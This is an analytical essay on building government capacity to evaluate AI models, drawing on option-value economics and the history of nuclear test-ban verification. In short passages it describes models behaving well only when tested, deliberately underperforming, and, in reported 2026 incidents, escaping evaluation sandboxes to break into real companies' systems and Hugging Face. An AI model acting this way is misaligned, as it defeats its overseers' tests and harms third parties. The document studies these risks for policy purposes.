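# AI evaluation capacity as a prerequisite for regulation, treaties and verification

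## What evaluation capacity is, and what rules would use it for

Governments that want to regulate advanced AI need to know what a given model can do and how it tends to behave, and the usual way to find out is to test it. Evaluation capacity is the ability to run such tests well enough that other people can rely on the results. Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may sell a new model, and its only evidence is a report in which the company concludes that the model would give no real help to someone planning a cyberattack. The regulator cannot tell how hard the company's testers tried to get such help out of the model, whether they tested the version that will go on sale, or whether they left out a result they disliked.

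This case is invented, but it illustrates a real problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information about the most capable ("frontier") systems rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to show whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. The paper argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the results of this practice in other industries. Public bodies that want to test a model themselves may also have to wait for access. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

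### Capability, propensity and elicitation

A model evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. It can measure a capability, something the model can do, or a propensity, something it tends to do when it has the chance. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) used this distinction in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which proposed testing models for dangers on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Finding a software flaw and writing the code to exploit it is a capability, and a tester can check for it by giving the model a flawed program and seeing whether it gets in. To test for a propensity such as resisting shutdown, the tester has to give the model a believable opportunity to avoid being switched off and watch what it does.

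Shevlane and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for combining evidence about capabilities and propensities, which is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Releasing such a model safely then requires strong controls against misuse and strong evidence about its propensities, which is usually the weaker of the two. A model that says in a test that it does not mind being switched off has shown only that it says so, and it may act differently when it has a real opportunity. A model that can recognise a test may also behave well only during the test.

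Capability tests have a different weakness. A model that breaks into the practice system has the ability to do so, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary document that makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists the main elicitation techniques: more computing time per answer, access to tools, supporting software that lets the model work in steps, better-worded instructions and further training. Shevlane and colleagues recall that the language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance. A careful tester in those early months would have underestimated its ability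 without making any identifiable mistake.

The rule for counting attempts can change a result a great deal. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, records tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that used "pass@5" scoring, which counts a task as solved if the model solves it in any of five attempts. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Whether the 20% or the 67% figure matters depends on whether a real attacker could try again. For this reason, the EU Code calls for testers to match the elicitation skill of the people likely to misuse the model.

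### Three public bodies

Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes in 2023. Eleven jurisdictions have since followed a similar model, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI website.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests leading models before and after release. The OECD's register entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), classifies it as an advisory body, and it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

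Its American counterpart is a small centre in the Commerce Department that also relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, is the only one of the three with legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

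### The five parts of evaluation capacity

A legal power to test AI models is of little use to an office that cannot test them well. Good testing requires methods, people, software, access to the model and secure facilities, and a shortage of any of these damages the results in a different way.

A regulator without its own evaluation methods has to use the company's. Martino Lena's complaint about the AI Office is roughly that companies still partly define what compliance and safety mean, and that they decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. An office in that position can confirm that a company followed its plan but has little basis for saying the plan was good. The EU Code sets three standards for an evaluation method. Its results should be accurate within the test setting (internal validity) and a fair guide to behaviour outside it (external validity), and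 other researchers should be able to obtain them again (reproducibility). A hacking test whose answers have leaked into the model's training data fails the first standard. A test that uses tidy puzzles may meet it and still be a poor guide to what happens on a defended network.

Inexperienced evaluators get wrong results even with good methods, often for mundane reasons. If a software bug stops the model from using a tool, or the model declines the task, the log records a failure. An experienced evaluator finds the problem by reading the transcripts, but a beginner reports that the model lacks the ability. The EU Code suggests that evaluators have a doctorate or equivalent experience, have developed a recognised evaluation method, or have worked for three years in a relevant field. It also suggests that teams combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being evaluated. Such people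 are expensive. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which also reports that staff have left and that the centre has no permanent leader.

Evaluation software gives the model its task and tools, runs the test many times, and records and scores every step. Many teams without shared software write their own. When two of these teams get different results, nobody can tell whether the models differed or only the software around them. Without shared software, a regulator also cannot rerun a company's test to check it.

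Access matters because the publicly sold version of a model usually has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Testing only that version shows how well the safeguards work but reveals little about the abilities behind them, which a determined user may be able to unlock. The EU Code therefore says that evaluators should have, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its internal signals and written reasoning. It also gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Outside evaluators cannot count on such terms. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who do grant access mostly do so through one-off contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), the physicist who set up the American centre, writes that its first team needed to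 work inside the leading companies and had "neither the funding nor the access to do it".

Secure facilities have to prevent both theft of the model and its escape. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread itself could end with the model spreading. Testing has not yet led to anything that serious, but several models did get out of their test environments in 2026. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test, one of Google's Gemini models found information online, guessed login details and entered the systems of three real companies. A system running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Taylor notes that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A government laboratory that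 asks for the least-safeguarded version of a model will have to persuade the developer that it can contain the model better than these wealthy companies did when testing their own products.

### Four uses of a result

How good a test has to be depends on how its result will be used. The result can inform a policy, trigger a legal duty, prove a breach or verify a promise between states. Each of these uses requires stronger evidence than the one before, mainly because more people have a reason to dispute the result and a mistake has more serious consequences.

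A minister deciding whether to spend money on defences against AI-assisted hacking needs to know whether models are getting better at hacking and roughly how fast. Rough figures are enough, because several imperfect tests that show the same trend are informative together, and the government can change course next year. The OECD post argues that better evaluation would let policymakers decide faster and with more confidence. The results don't bind anyone at this stage, so there is not much reason to fight them.

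That changes once a test result triggers a duty. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra obligations for its provider, and the criteria include evaluations of the model's capabilities. In the United States, Taylor reports, an executive order uses a classified test of hacking ability to define a "covered frontier model". The testing framework is voluntary, and the White House had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September 2026. In such cases, the evidence has to show whether a particular model is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 50% and a model scores 48% with a margin of error of five points, the result is precise enough for the minister but not for an official who must decide whether the duty applies. The company may also prefer a low score, so the official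 needs assurance that someone seriously tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

A duty can fall on a company that has done nothing wrong, but a finding of breach accuses the company and may carry a fine, so its lawyers will examine the test in detail. They will ask which version the testers used, whether its settings matched those of the product, who handled the data, and whether anyone else has obtained the same result. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can run its own evaluation in such cases if the documents it has gathered are insufficient, and the Commission can request access, including to source code.

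Even excellent evidence of what a model did may not settle whether the law forbids it. The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. Both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves, so the basic facts are hardly in doubt. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

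Agreements between states usually have no court that can order disclosure and fine a party for lying. If two rival governments promised not to build models beyond a certain level of hacking ability, either could use its intelligence services to hide a violation, and either could suspect the other's inspectors of stealing the model or inventing a bad result. Evidence of compliance would have to convince a government that trusts neither the developer nor, perhaps, the tester. It would also have to show that the model under test is the real one and that no stronger model is running elsewhere.

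Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI companies on four levels of confidence. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the highest level as "treaty-grade", meaning that it could support international agreements.

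This ordering assumes the stakes are otherwise similar. A government considering a ban on a whole class of models would want better evidence than an official needs to trigger a minor reporting duty.

### Alignment difficulty

What evaluations will find, and how far anyone can trust them, depends partly on how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably pursue what its developers intend, which nobody yet knows. If this alignment problem is easy, ordinary training methods are enough, most of the remaining danger comes from people misusing capable models, and propensity tests mainly check that developers did the routine work. In an intermediate case, the methods work only for developers who take enough care, and good tests are very useful to regulators because they can identify those developers. If alignment is hard, no available method works on the most capable systems, and some of those systems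 may pass propensity tests while pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Capability tests could still warn governments that models are nearing a dangerous level of capability, though a model that deliberately underperforms would make those tests less reliable too. The argument for building evaluation capacity early is that it would keep useful choices open in all three cases.

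## The option-value argument, premise by premise

Economists use the term option value for the value of being able to act later, whether or not anyone does. A government with trained evaluators could enforce a testing rule soon after adopting one, and that ability may be worth paying for even while no such rule exists. Whether it is worth the price depends on several assumptions that advocates tend to treat as one.

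### Forests and factories

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied decisions that permanently destroy something whose value is still uncertain. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A common shortcut is to replace the forest's uncertain future value with its average and compare that with the road's value. Henry proved that this shortcut leads even risk-neutral planners to choose the irreversible option too often, because it ignores that they could spare the forest now, may learn more about its value, and could still build the road later.

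*Quasi-option value*, an OECD textbook chapter, gives a numerical example of this. A government leaves a forest standing this year and decides next year whether to clear it for farming. By then it will know whether the forest contains something valuable, such as useful genetic material. Over the two years, keeping a valuable forest yields 320, keeping one of low value yields 60, and clearing either in the second year yields 140. Suppose the forest is equally likely to be of high or low value. A government that had to decide today how to use the forest next year would plan to keep it, for an average of (320 + 60)/2 = 190. If it can wait, it will keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one, for an average of (320 + 140)/2 = 230. The option value is the difference, 40.

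Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If P is next year's benefit from preservation, D is next year's benefit from development, and E stands for the average over all possible outcomes, then

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

The first term is the expected value of choosing after the planner learns the facts, and the second is the expected value of choosing today based on the averages. The difference cannot be negative, because the planner can ignore new information. It is zero if nothing the planner could learn would change the decision.

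Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), applied similar reasoning to companies. A firm that can build a factory now or wait for next year's prices holds something like a financial call option, the right but not the obligation to buy an asset at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option, so building now is worthwhile only if the factory is worth more than its cost by at least the value of waiting. Fisher showed that this model and the forest model are formally equivalent.

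The argument so far favors waiting, but Dixit and Pindyck's 1995 article *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* points out that some investments create options. Research may lead to a patent, which the company can then choose whether to use. Buying land may give it the chance to open a mine. Greater uncertainty is a reason to delay the factory but speed up the research. A manager who counts only the research's direct returns may see it as a waste of money.

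The option value of evaluation capacity is the worth of having the means to act later, whereas the value of information is the worth of knowing which action is best. A government may have a good testing laboratory but not know what to regulate, or it may know which models are dangerous but lack the means to act because it cannot prove this in court.

Option value and the value of information are closely related in economists' models. Fisher notes that the freedom to postpone a project has value only because the decision maker will learn something by waiting. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann 1989) shows that option value cannot exceed the value of information in the whole decision. Evaluation capacity provides both, since the same test can warn a minister and help enforce a rule, so adding the two values together risks counting part of the benefit twice.

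### Waiting to regulate and preparing to regulate

Opponents of early AI laws also use the theory, because it can favour delay. *The Value of Waiting*, from the free-market think tank the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), applies real options theory (options on business projects rather than shares) to AI bills. It advises that when a technology is new, governments should often wait to see where problems arise, even if the law falls further behind.

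*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) shows why irreversibility alone cannot settle this dispute. A government that forces power stations to install filters cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. If the pollution does permanent damage, that is a reason to act early. In Pindyck's basic model, greater uncertainty about the cost of pollution raises the level of harm at which society should adopt an expensive policy. Which reason is stronger depends on the numbers in each case.

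AEI's advice concerns laws, and a strict licensing law is a lot like the factory, because it imposes large costs and legislatures rarely repeal such laws quickly. Hiring evaluators is more like the research, so a government could take AEI's advice on legislation and still build a testing centre. But the salaries and equipment are also sunk costs, and a finance minister could reasonably prefer to wait until it is clearer which tests the country will need. The case for starting now has to be that a centre started later would be ready too late, so the argument depends heavily on how long a centre takes to build.

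### How policy writers put it

*Radical Optionality* (2026), by Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, is the fullest statement of the argument in AI policy. It recommends that governments avoid overregulation for now while building the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. It starts from four assumptions: AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years; nobody knows what its abilities, risks and benefits will be; a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight; and the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build. Its proposals include reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, better hiring and more government testing of models, beginning with a permanent legal basis and more money for CAISI. The approach is "radical" in that it would set hardly any limit on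 the money, work and political goodwill that governments put into keeping their options open.

In a shorter version for a general audience, Bullock (2026) claims that this strategy is better than the status quo under most worldviews. People who want strict regulation soon will find it inadequate but still an improvement. AI companies may prefer it too, he suggests, because a sudden public demand for regulation would otherwise fall to agencies that do not know what they are doing. After US officials restricted two AI companies and then lifted the restrictions, a 2026 article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, similarly warned that a government without technical staff and standard tests may have no response to the next dangerous model except a crackdown.

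Other writers argue more cautiously, for "low-regret" policies. In decision theory, regret is the gap between the outcome of a choice and the outcome of the best alternative. A low-regret measure has only small downsides if it proves unnecessary. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the US think tank Institute for Progress, responds to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced systems. Its recommendations deal mainly with the danger that AI will take over AI research and speed it up. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, but they think it will be impossible without preparation.

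They set five conditions for a low-regret measure. It should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be cheap or clearly beneficial even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should also not disadvantage cautious laboratories and countries, or create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. They think one measure that passes is a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, more than eight times its present $10 million, with a staff of 184. Another is research on verification, a field in which they estimate barely 50 people work worldwide. They list their proposals for talks with China under "creating option value for international cooperation".

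Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Verification for International AI Governance*, writing that "investments in verification today can shape the political possibilities of tomorrow". They judge that states could not yet verify an agreement regulating computation in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which new methods of verifying missiles helped make possible.

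These writers agree about what to build but not about how much it is worth. Winter and Bullock's nearly unlimited budget makes sense only if one takes the prospect of transformative AI seriously. Fist and colleagues can assume less because they try to keep the loss small in case the danger never comes. Their low-regret argument is enough to justify a testing centre that costs tens of millions of dollars, and it is much easier to defend.

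### The six premises

None of these authors sets out the whole argument for evaluation capacity step by step. Put together, it needs six premises:

1. Enforceable rules on AI models need measurement.
2. Evaluation capacity takes a long time to build.
3. Capacity built for one use also serves others.
4. It keeps its worth until a government needs it.
5. It is useful at every level of alignment difficulty.
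6. Building it does no harm that offsets the benefit.

The need for measurement is clearest in rules that require a test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed American framework, describes a mandatory CAISI evaluation before each release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, argues more broadly in SiliconANGLE's *AI policy without proof is just politics* (2025) that rules without independent and continuous evaluation risk being "ambitious in principle, but unenforceable in practice". He also co-founded LMArena, an evaluation company, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

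Many rules can be enforced without testing a model. California and New York, for example, require developers of frontier models to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, and an official can check that a document exists without running a model. The premise would fail if rules of this kind, or limits on computing power, could achieve most of what governments want. It would also be weakened if past regulators had usually passed rules first and then developed the necessary measurements without much difficulty.

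Winter and Bullock argue that building evaluation capacity takes time because experts are scarce, government hiring is slow, private salaries can be orders of magnitude higher, and secure testing takes work to set up. They conclude that a government that starts only when the dangers are unmistakable will probably be too late. These are good reasons to expect delay, but they do not establish how many years it would last. If a government could assemble a reliable team in a few months, or hire a private testing company to do the work, it would have little reason to start early.

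The case for shared use is strong in domestic policy. Fist and colleagues want CAISI's evaluations to inform the agencies that deal with disease, cyberattacks and financial risk. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* adds that standardised evaluations could support different regulatory approaches in different regions and lower costs for companies that work across borders. The case is harder to make for treaties. Harack and colleagues expect states to verify rules on computation mainly through controls on AI chips, including special hardware in data centres, and people who are good at testing a model's hacking skills may know nothing about building such hardware. If every use required its own staff and tools, a government would have to guess which rule was coming before investing in either, and would lose most of the benefit of flexibility.

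A financial option keeps its terms until it expires, but evaluation capacity declines as evaluators resign and new models make old tests obsolete. Dixit and Pindyck's article gives a closer parallel in the American farmers and copper producers of the mid-1980s, most of whom stayed in business through a collapse in prices. If they had closed, they would have lost their skilled workers, and reassembling the business later would have been expensive. A government likewise preserves an evaluation team by keeping it at work. The premise fails if so little of the capacity is still usable when a rule arrives that the government has to start again.

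Alignment difficulty is only one way the future could differ from what governments expect. Winter and Bullock say their strategy should work in a wide range of futures, but they acknowledge that preparation would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalled, and might not be enough if dangerous systems were already close. To refute the claim about alignment, a critic would have to find a level of difficulty at which test results wouldn't affect any decision. This could happen if ordinary training made every model safe, or if dangerous models reliably passed the tests.

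Building evaluation capacity could do offsetting harm in several ways. Winter and Bullock discuss one at length, which is that regulators given a new tool may use it where it isn't needed. They answer that testing and hiring give an agency little power to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise it. Bullock admits that he cannot promise there will be no abuse. Another possible harm is false reassurance, since officials might trust a dangerous model because of a weak test. Evidence that testing programmes had often led to worse rules or misplaced trust, and that this harm outweighed their benefits, would refute the premise.

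### An illustrative calculation

Most of these premises can be partly true, which weakens the argument without defeating it. A simple model with invented figures shows how much the argument can weaken before it fails.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a government adopts a binding rule on AI models in year 3. If it has built no evaluation capacity by then, the rule goes unenforced for three years while it catches up. Each year of enforcement is worth 100 units. Building the capacity now costs 20, and a share s of it is still usable when the rule arrives. The net value of building now is

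0.3 × 3 × 100 × s − 20 = 90s − 20.

If half the capacity is still usable (s = 0.5), the net value is 25. At s = 0.2 it is −2, and the break-even point is s = 20/90, or about 0.22.

The gain of 25 is an average of two outcomes. There is a 70% chance that no rule arrives and the government loses the 20 it spent, and a 30% chance that it gets three years of half-strength enforcement, worth 150, for a net gain of 130. An auditor looking back would therefore probably find that the money had bought nothing, even though the decision to spend it was sensible.

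Winter and Bullock make this point with more extreme numbers. They argue that even if the money for some measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of a positive effect on the AI transition would justify the cost a thousand times over. That is true only if success is worth 20,000 times the cost, or about $1.7 trillion for one year of an $84 million testing centre. Preventing a catastrophe might be worth that much, but a slightly better rule would not be. The same reasoning could also justify almost any AI policy to which someone assigned a 5% chance of helping.

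The illustrative model multiplies the chance of a rule, the years of delay, the value of enforcement and the usable share, then subtracts the cost. Starting from s = 0.5, halving any one of the four multiplied inputs cuts the net value from 25 to 2.5, while halving the cost raises it only to 35. The table gives the break-even level of each input, with the others held fixed.

| Input | Starting value | Break-even value |
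|---|---|---|
| Chance of a binding rule | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Years unenforced without capacity | 3 | 1.3 |
| Worth of an enforced year | 100 | 44 |
| Share still usable | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Cost of building now | 20 | 45 |

How much each input matters in practice depends on how wrong its estimate could be. Governments can estimate the cost fairly well. The delay is less certain, and if a government could catch up in one year instead of three, building early would lose 5. The usable share could be almost anything between zero and one. The worth of an enforced year is the hardest to estimate, since one rule might prevent a disaster and another might produce only paperwork. I think the usable share and the worth of an enforced year matter most, and an evaluation centre can do much to change only the usable share.

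The formula omits upkeep. Suppose keeping staff and tests current costs 4 a year for three years, or 12 in total. If this raises the usable share from 0.2 to 0.5, it adds 27 to the benefit and turns a loss of 2 into a gain of 13. If it doesn't change the usable share, the loss grows to 14. The formula also omits a saving. A government that waits must still pay for capacity if the rule arrives, so building early saves an expected 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3 when half the early work is still usable.

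A government may also face several possible rules at once. A second rule with a 0.1 chance and the same stakes would add 15 at s = 0.5, if the same capacity could serve both. But the formula treats half the capacity as half as valuable as all of it, which often overstates its value. For example, a regulator with excellent staff but no access to the model may be unable to enforce anything.

Most awkwardly, the argument ignores the effect capacity may have on the chance of a rule being passed. If a working test centre makes legislators more willing to act and the chance rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the net value at s = 0.5 rises to 40. If voluntary testing convinces them that no law is necessary and the chance falls to 0.2, the net value falls to 10, and the country also loses the benefit of the rule in later years. The effect could be larger for treaties because states often will not sign an agreement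 they cannot verify, as Fist and colleagues note from the history of nuclear arms control. All of this assumes that the rule is worth enforcing. For critics who expect regulators to misuse their powers, an enforced year may have a negative value, and anything that makes the rule more likely or more effective adds to the harm.

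## Does measurement have to come before the rule?

American and Soviet diplomats argued over this question for years. From 1946 the United States held that no arms control agreement was worth having without a working way to check it, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first. In 1958, when both governments were considering a ban on nuclear tests, President Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Khrushchev had dismissed such studies as a way to delay the ban and doubted that experts could solve a political problem, as Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, but he agreed to them within weeks of the letter.

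Eisenhower treated measurement as necessary for any rule. A weaker view is that measurement is enabling, in that it makes agreement possible where one side would otherwise refuse. Neither view implies that measurement is sufficient to bring about a rule.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva in July 1958 for the Conference of Experts, to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Explosions in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect because they send out sound and radio waves or leave radioactive debris. If a bomb is buried deeply enough to contain its debris, the only sign is that the ground shakes. Earthquakes also shake the ground, and about ten a day produce waves as large as those from Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test in 1957. Rainier was then the only contained underground explosion on record. Richards and Zavales (1996) give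 the history in detail in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*.

The experts had one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward on every side, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, and at some stations the ground should first move down. The method proved very unreliable, because a weak signal often grows out of the background noise without a clear first movement. It was also easy to cheat. Western experts pointed out that switching a few wires at a station would turn an upward movement into a downward one on the record, so they did not want to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

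The number of stations depended on the smallest bomb the network had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts plus ten ships, which was supposed to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

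This agreement lasted about four months. New American underground tests in October 1958 led US seismologists to conclude that the network would reach 90% only at about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. A US government panel thought a factor of ten more likely.

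When the scientists met again in late 1959, they could not agree on what the new data showed. Both sides fitted a line relating an explosion's yield Y, in kilotons, to its seismic magnitude M, a logarithmic measure of the strength of its waves:

American fit: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet fit: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The lines cross at about 45 kilotons, so the two sides nearly agreed about large bombs. But for one kiloton, the American line gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet line 4.2. Because small earthquakes are far more common than larger ones, this half-unit gap led the Americans to estimate that 25,000 earthquakes a year exceed the magnitude of a one-kiloton bomb, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

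Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a test ban. He found no sign that the Americans had orders to disagree or that the Soviet scientists were arguing insincerely. The data were uncertain enough for each side to read them sincerely in its government's favour. The Soviet delegation also rejected the American data because the seismographs did not match the model specified in 1958. The historical study *Seismograph Diplomacy* finds that the lack of standard instruments hampered the talks, because stations recorded different frequencies and ranges.

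### What the 1963 treaty left out

By early 1963 the argument had narrowed to how many suspicious events in the Soviet Union foreign inspectors could visit each year. President Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections and Khrushchev offered two or three. That summer they gave up on a complete ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It had no verification provisions, because each side expected to monitor the other from outside its territory.

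The ban mostly covered tests that the parties could detect, as one would expect if measurement is an enabling condition. But it also covered tests in space and in inland waters, even though a Pentagon panel had judged a year earlier that these would be hard to detect. Governments may accept a gap in detection when they think a cheater would gain little.

The omission allowed the nuclear powers to carry out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week. Richards and Zavales think that doubts about seismic monitoring did much to prevent a full ban, but they also show that these doubts were exaggerated. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the true figure was about zero.

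The better method was to compare seismic waves that travel through the Earth's interior with those that spread along its surface. Explosions produce weak surface waves. When an earthquake and an explosion have equally strong interior waves, the earthquake's surface waves average 0.8 magnitude units higher, which makes them about six times as large. A later study of events of magnitude 4.5 and above found that seismologists could recognise 90% as earthquakes because they began too deep or too far out at sea to be explosions, and could identify all the rest by comparing waves. Researchers began publishing this work in 1963, too late for the negotiators. By the end of the decade, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network.

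If detection had been the only obstacle, a full test ban should have been possible by about 1970, but it took until 1996. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but Barth considers this limit only a marginal restriction. Opponents such as the physicist Edward Teller wanted testing to continue regardless of what seismologists could detect, and the US military made a vigorous underground testing programme a condition of supporting even the 1963 treaty.

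The military's conditions also included better monitoring. According to Richards and Zavales, the largest improvements came from watching real underground tests after the treaty, not from the research done for the earlier negotiations. In this case, a partial rule came first and helped produce the measurement for a fuller one.

Eisenhower's approach of settling measurement before the rule still has some merit. In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union were ready to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. Later research showed that this magnitude corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, because rock differs in how well it transmits the energy of an explosion. A treaty with that threshold would have held the Soviet Union to a quarter of the American limit without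 either government knowing it.

### Twenty years of trials

In 1973 two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left another meeting of seismologists in Geneva convinced that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system (Console 2025, *The GSE Story*). Sweden proposed a permanent body, and in 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts. The non-nuclear states that backed the group wanted, in part, to answer the claim that nobody could verify a ban on underground nuclear tests (Johnson 2009, *Unfinished Business*).

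The group's first design, from 1978, called for more than 50 stations. Each would routinely send a short summary of every signal it detected, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording only when somebody asked for it. The group then tried the system out on real data, mostly from earthquakes:

| Trial | What the group tested |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Exchange of signal summaries, mainly over the world weather service's network |
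| 1991 | Summaries and full recordings over faster links, with data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995–2000 | One prototype data centre, with more than 50 countries taking part |

The last trial began while governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and continued after they signed it. The prototype centre catalogued 99,212 events, and its software went to the treaty's permanent data centre in Vienna.

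The negotiating mandate called for an "effectively verifiable" ban and told the negotiators to take the group's work into account, according to the text published by the Acronym Institute. Johnson, who reported on the talks from Geneva, describes the design of the monitoring system as the most genuinely multilateral part of the negotiations. Peter Marshall, a British seismologist who had belonged to the group since 1976, coordinated much of the work. His experts set out what different networks could detect at different yields, so that delegations without their own specialists could understand the options. Delegates were no longer arguing about whether seismology could monitor a ban, but they still disagreed over questions such as whether to include satellites and how closely to watch each country's test site.

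The talks began for political reasons. The Cold War had ended, and the Soviet Union, France and the United States had each suspended testing between 1990 and 1992. Johnson thinks a re-elected President George H. W. Bush would probably have reversed the American suspension, which would have made the treaty much harder to negotiate. The CTBTO, which now runs the monitoring system, credits the expert group with keeping the idea of a ban alive when governments had no will to agree one. The CTBTO has an obvious interest in that story, but Johnson's account supports the more modest claim that when a treaty became politically possible, negotiators had a tested design and a group of scientists from both blocs who knew each other well.

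### A monitoring system without a treaty in force

The network now works very well. In October 2006, when it was only about 60% complete, more than 20 stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test, and the treaty's signatories received an automatic analysis within two hours. The network also detected North Korea's five later tests. By 2021 the CTBTO had certified 303 of the 337 planned facilities, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismic centre by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who worked there.

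The treaty, however, takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Doubts about verification featured heavily in that debate, even though Johnson judged that the American negotiators had obtained all the verification terms they considered essential. In June 2026 the CTBTO Youth Group (2026) still described the system's purpose as readiness for "when the Treaty enters into force".

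Until the treaty enters into force, no country can demand the on-site inspections it provides for. Even then, governments would decide whether a suspicious event was a violation. Johnson blames the deadlock on a ratification clause that most negotiators neglected until the last months, while a few states pressed for strict terms. Measurement was not enough here, although the treaty has helped establish a norm against testing that most countries observe.

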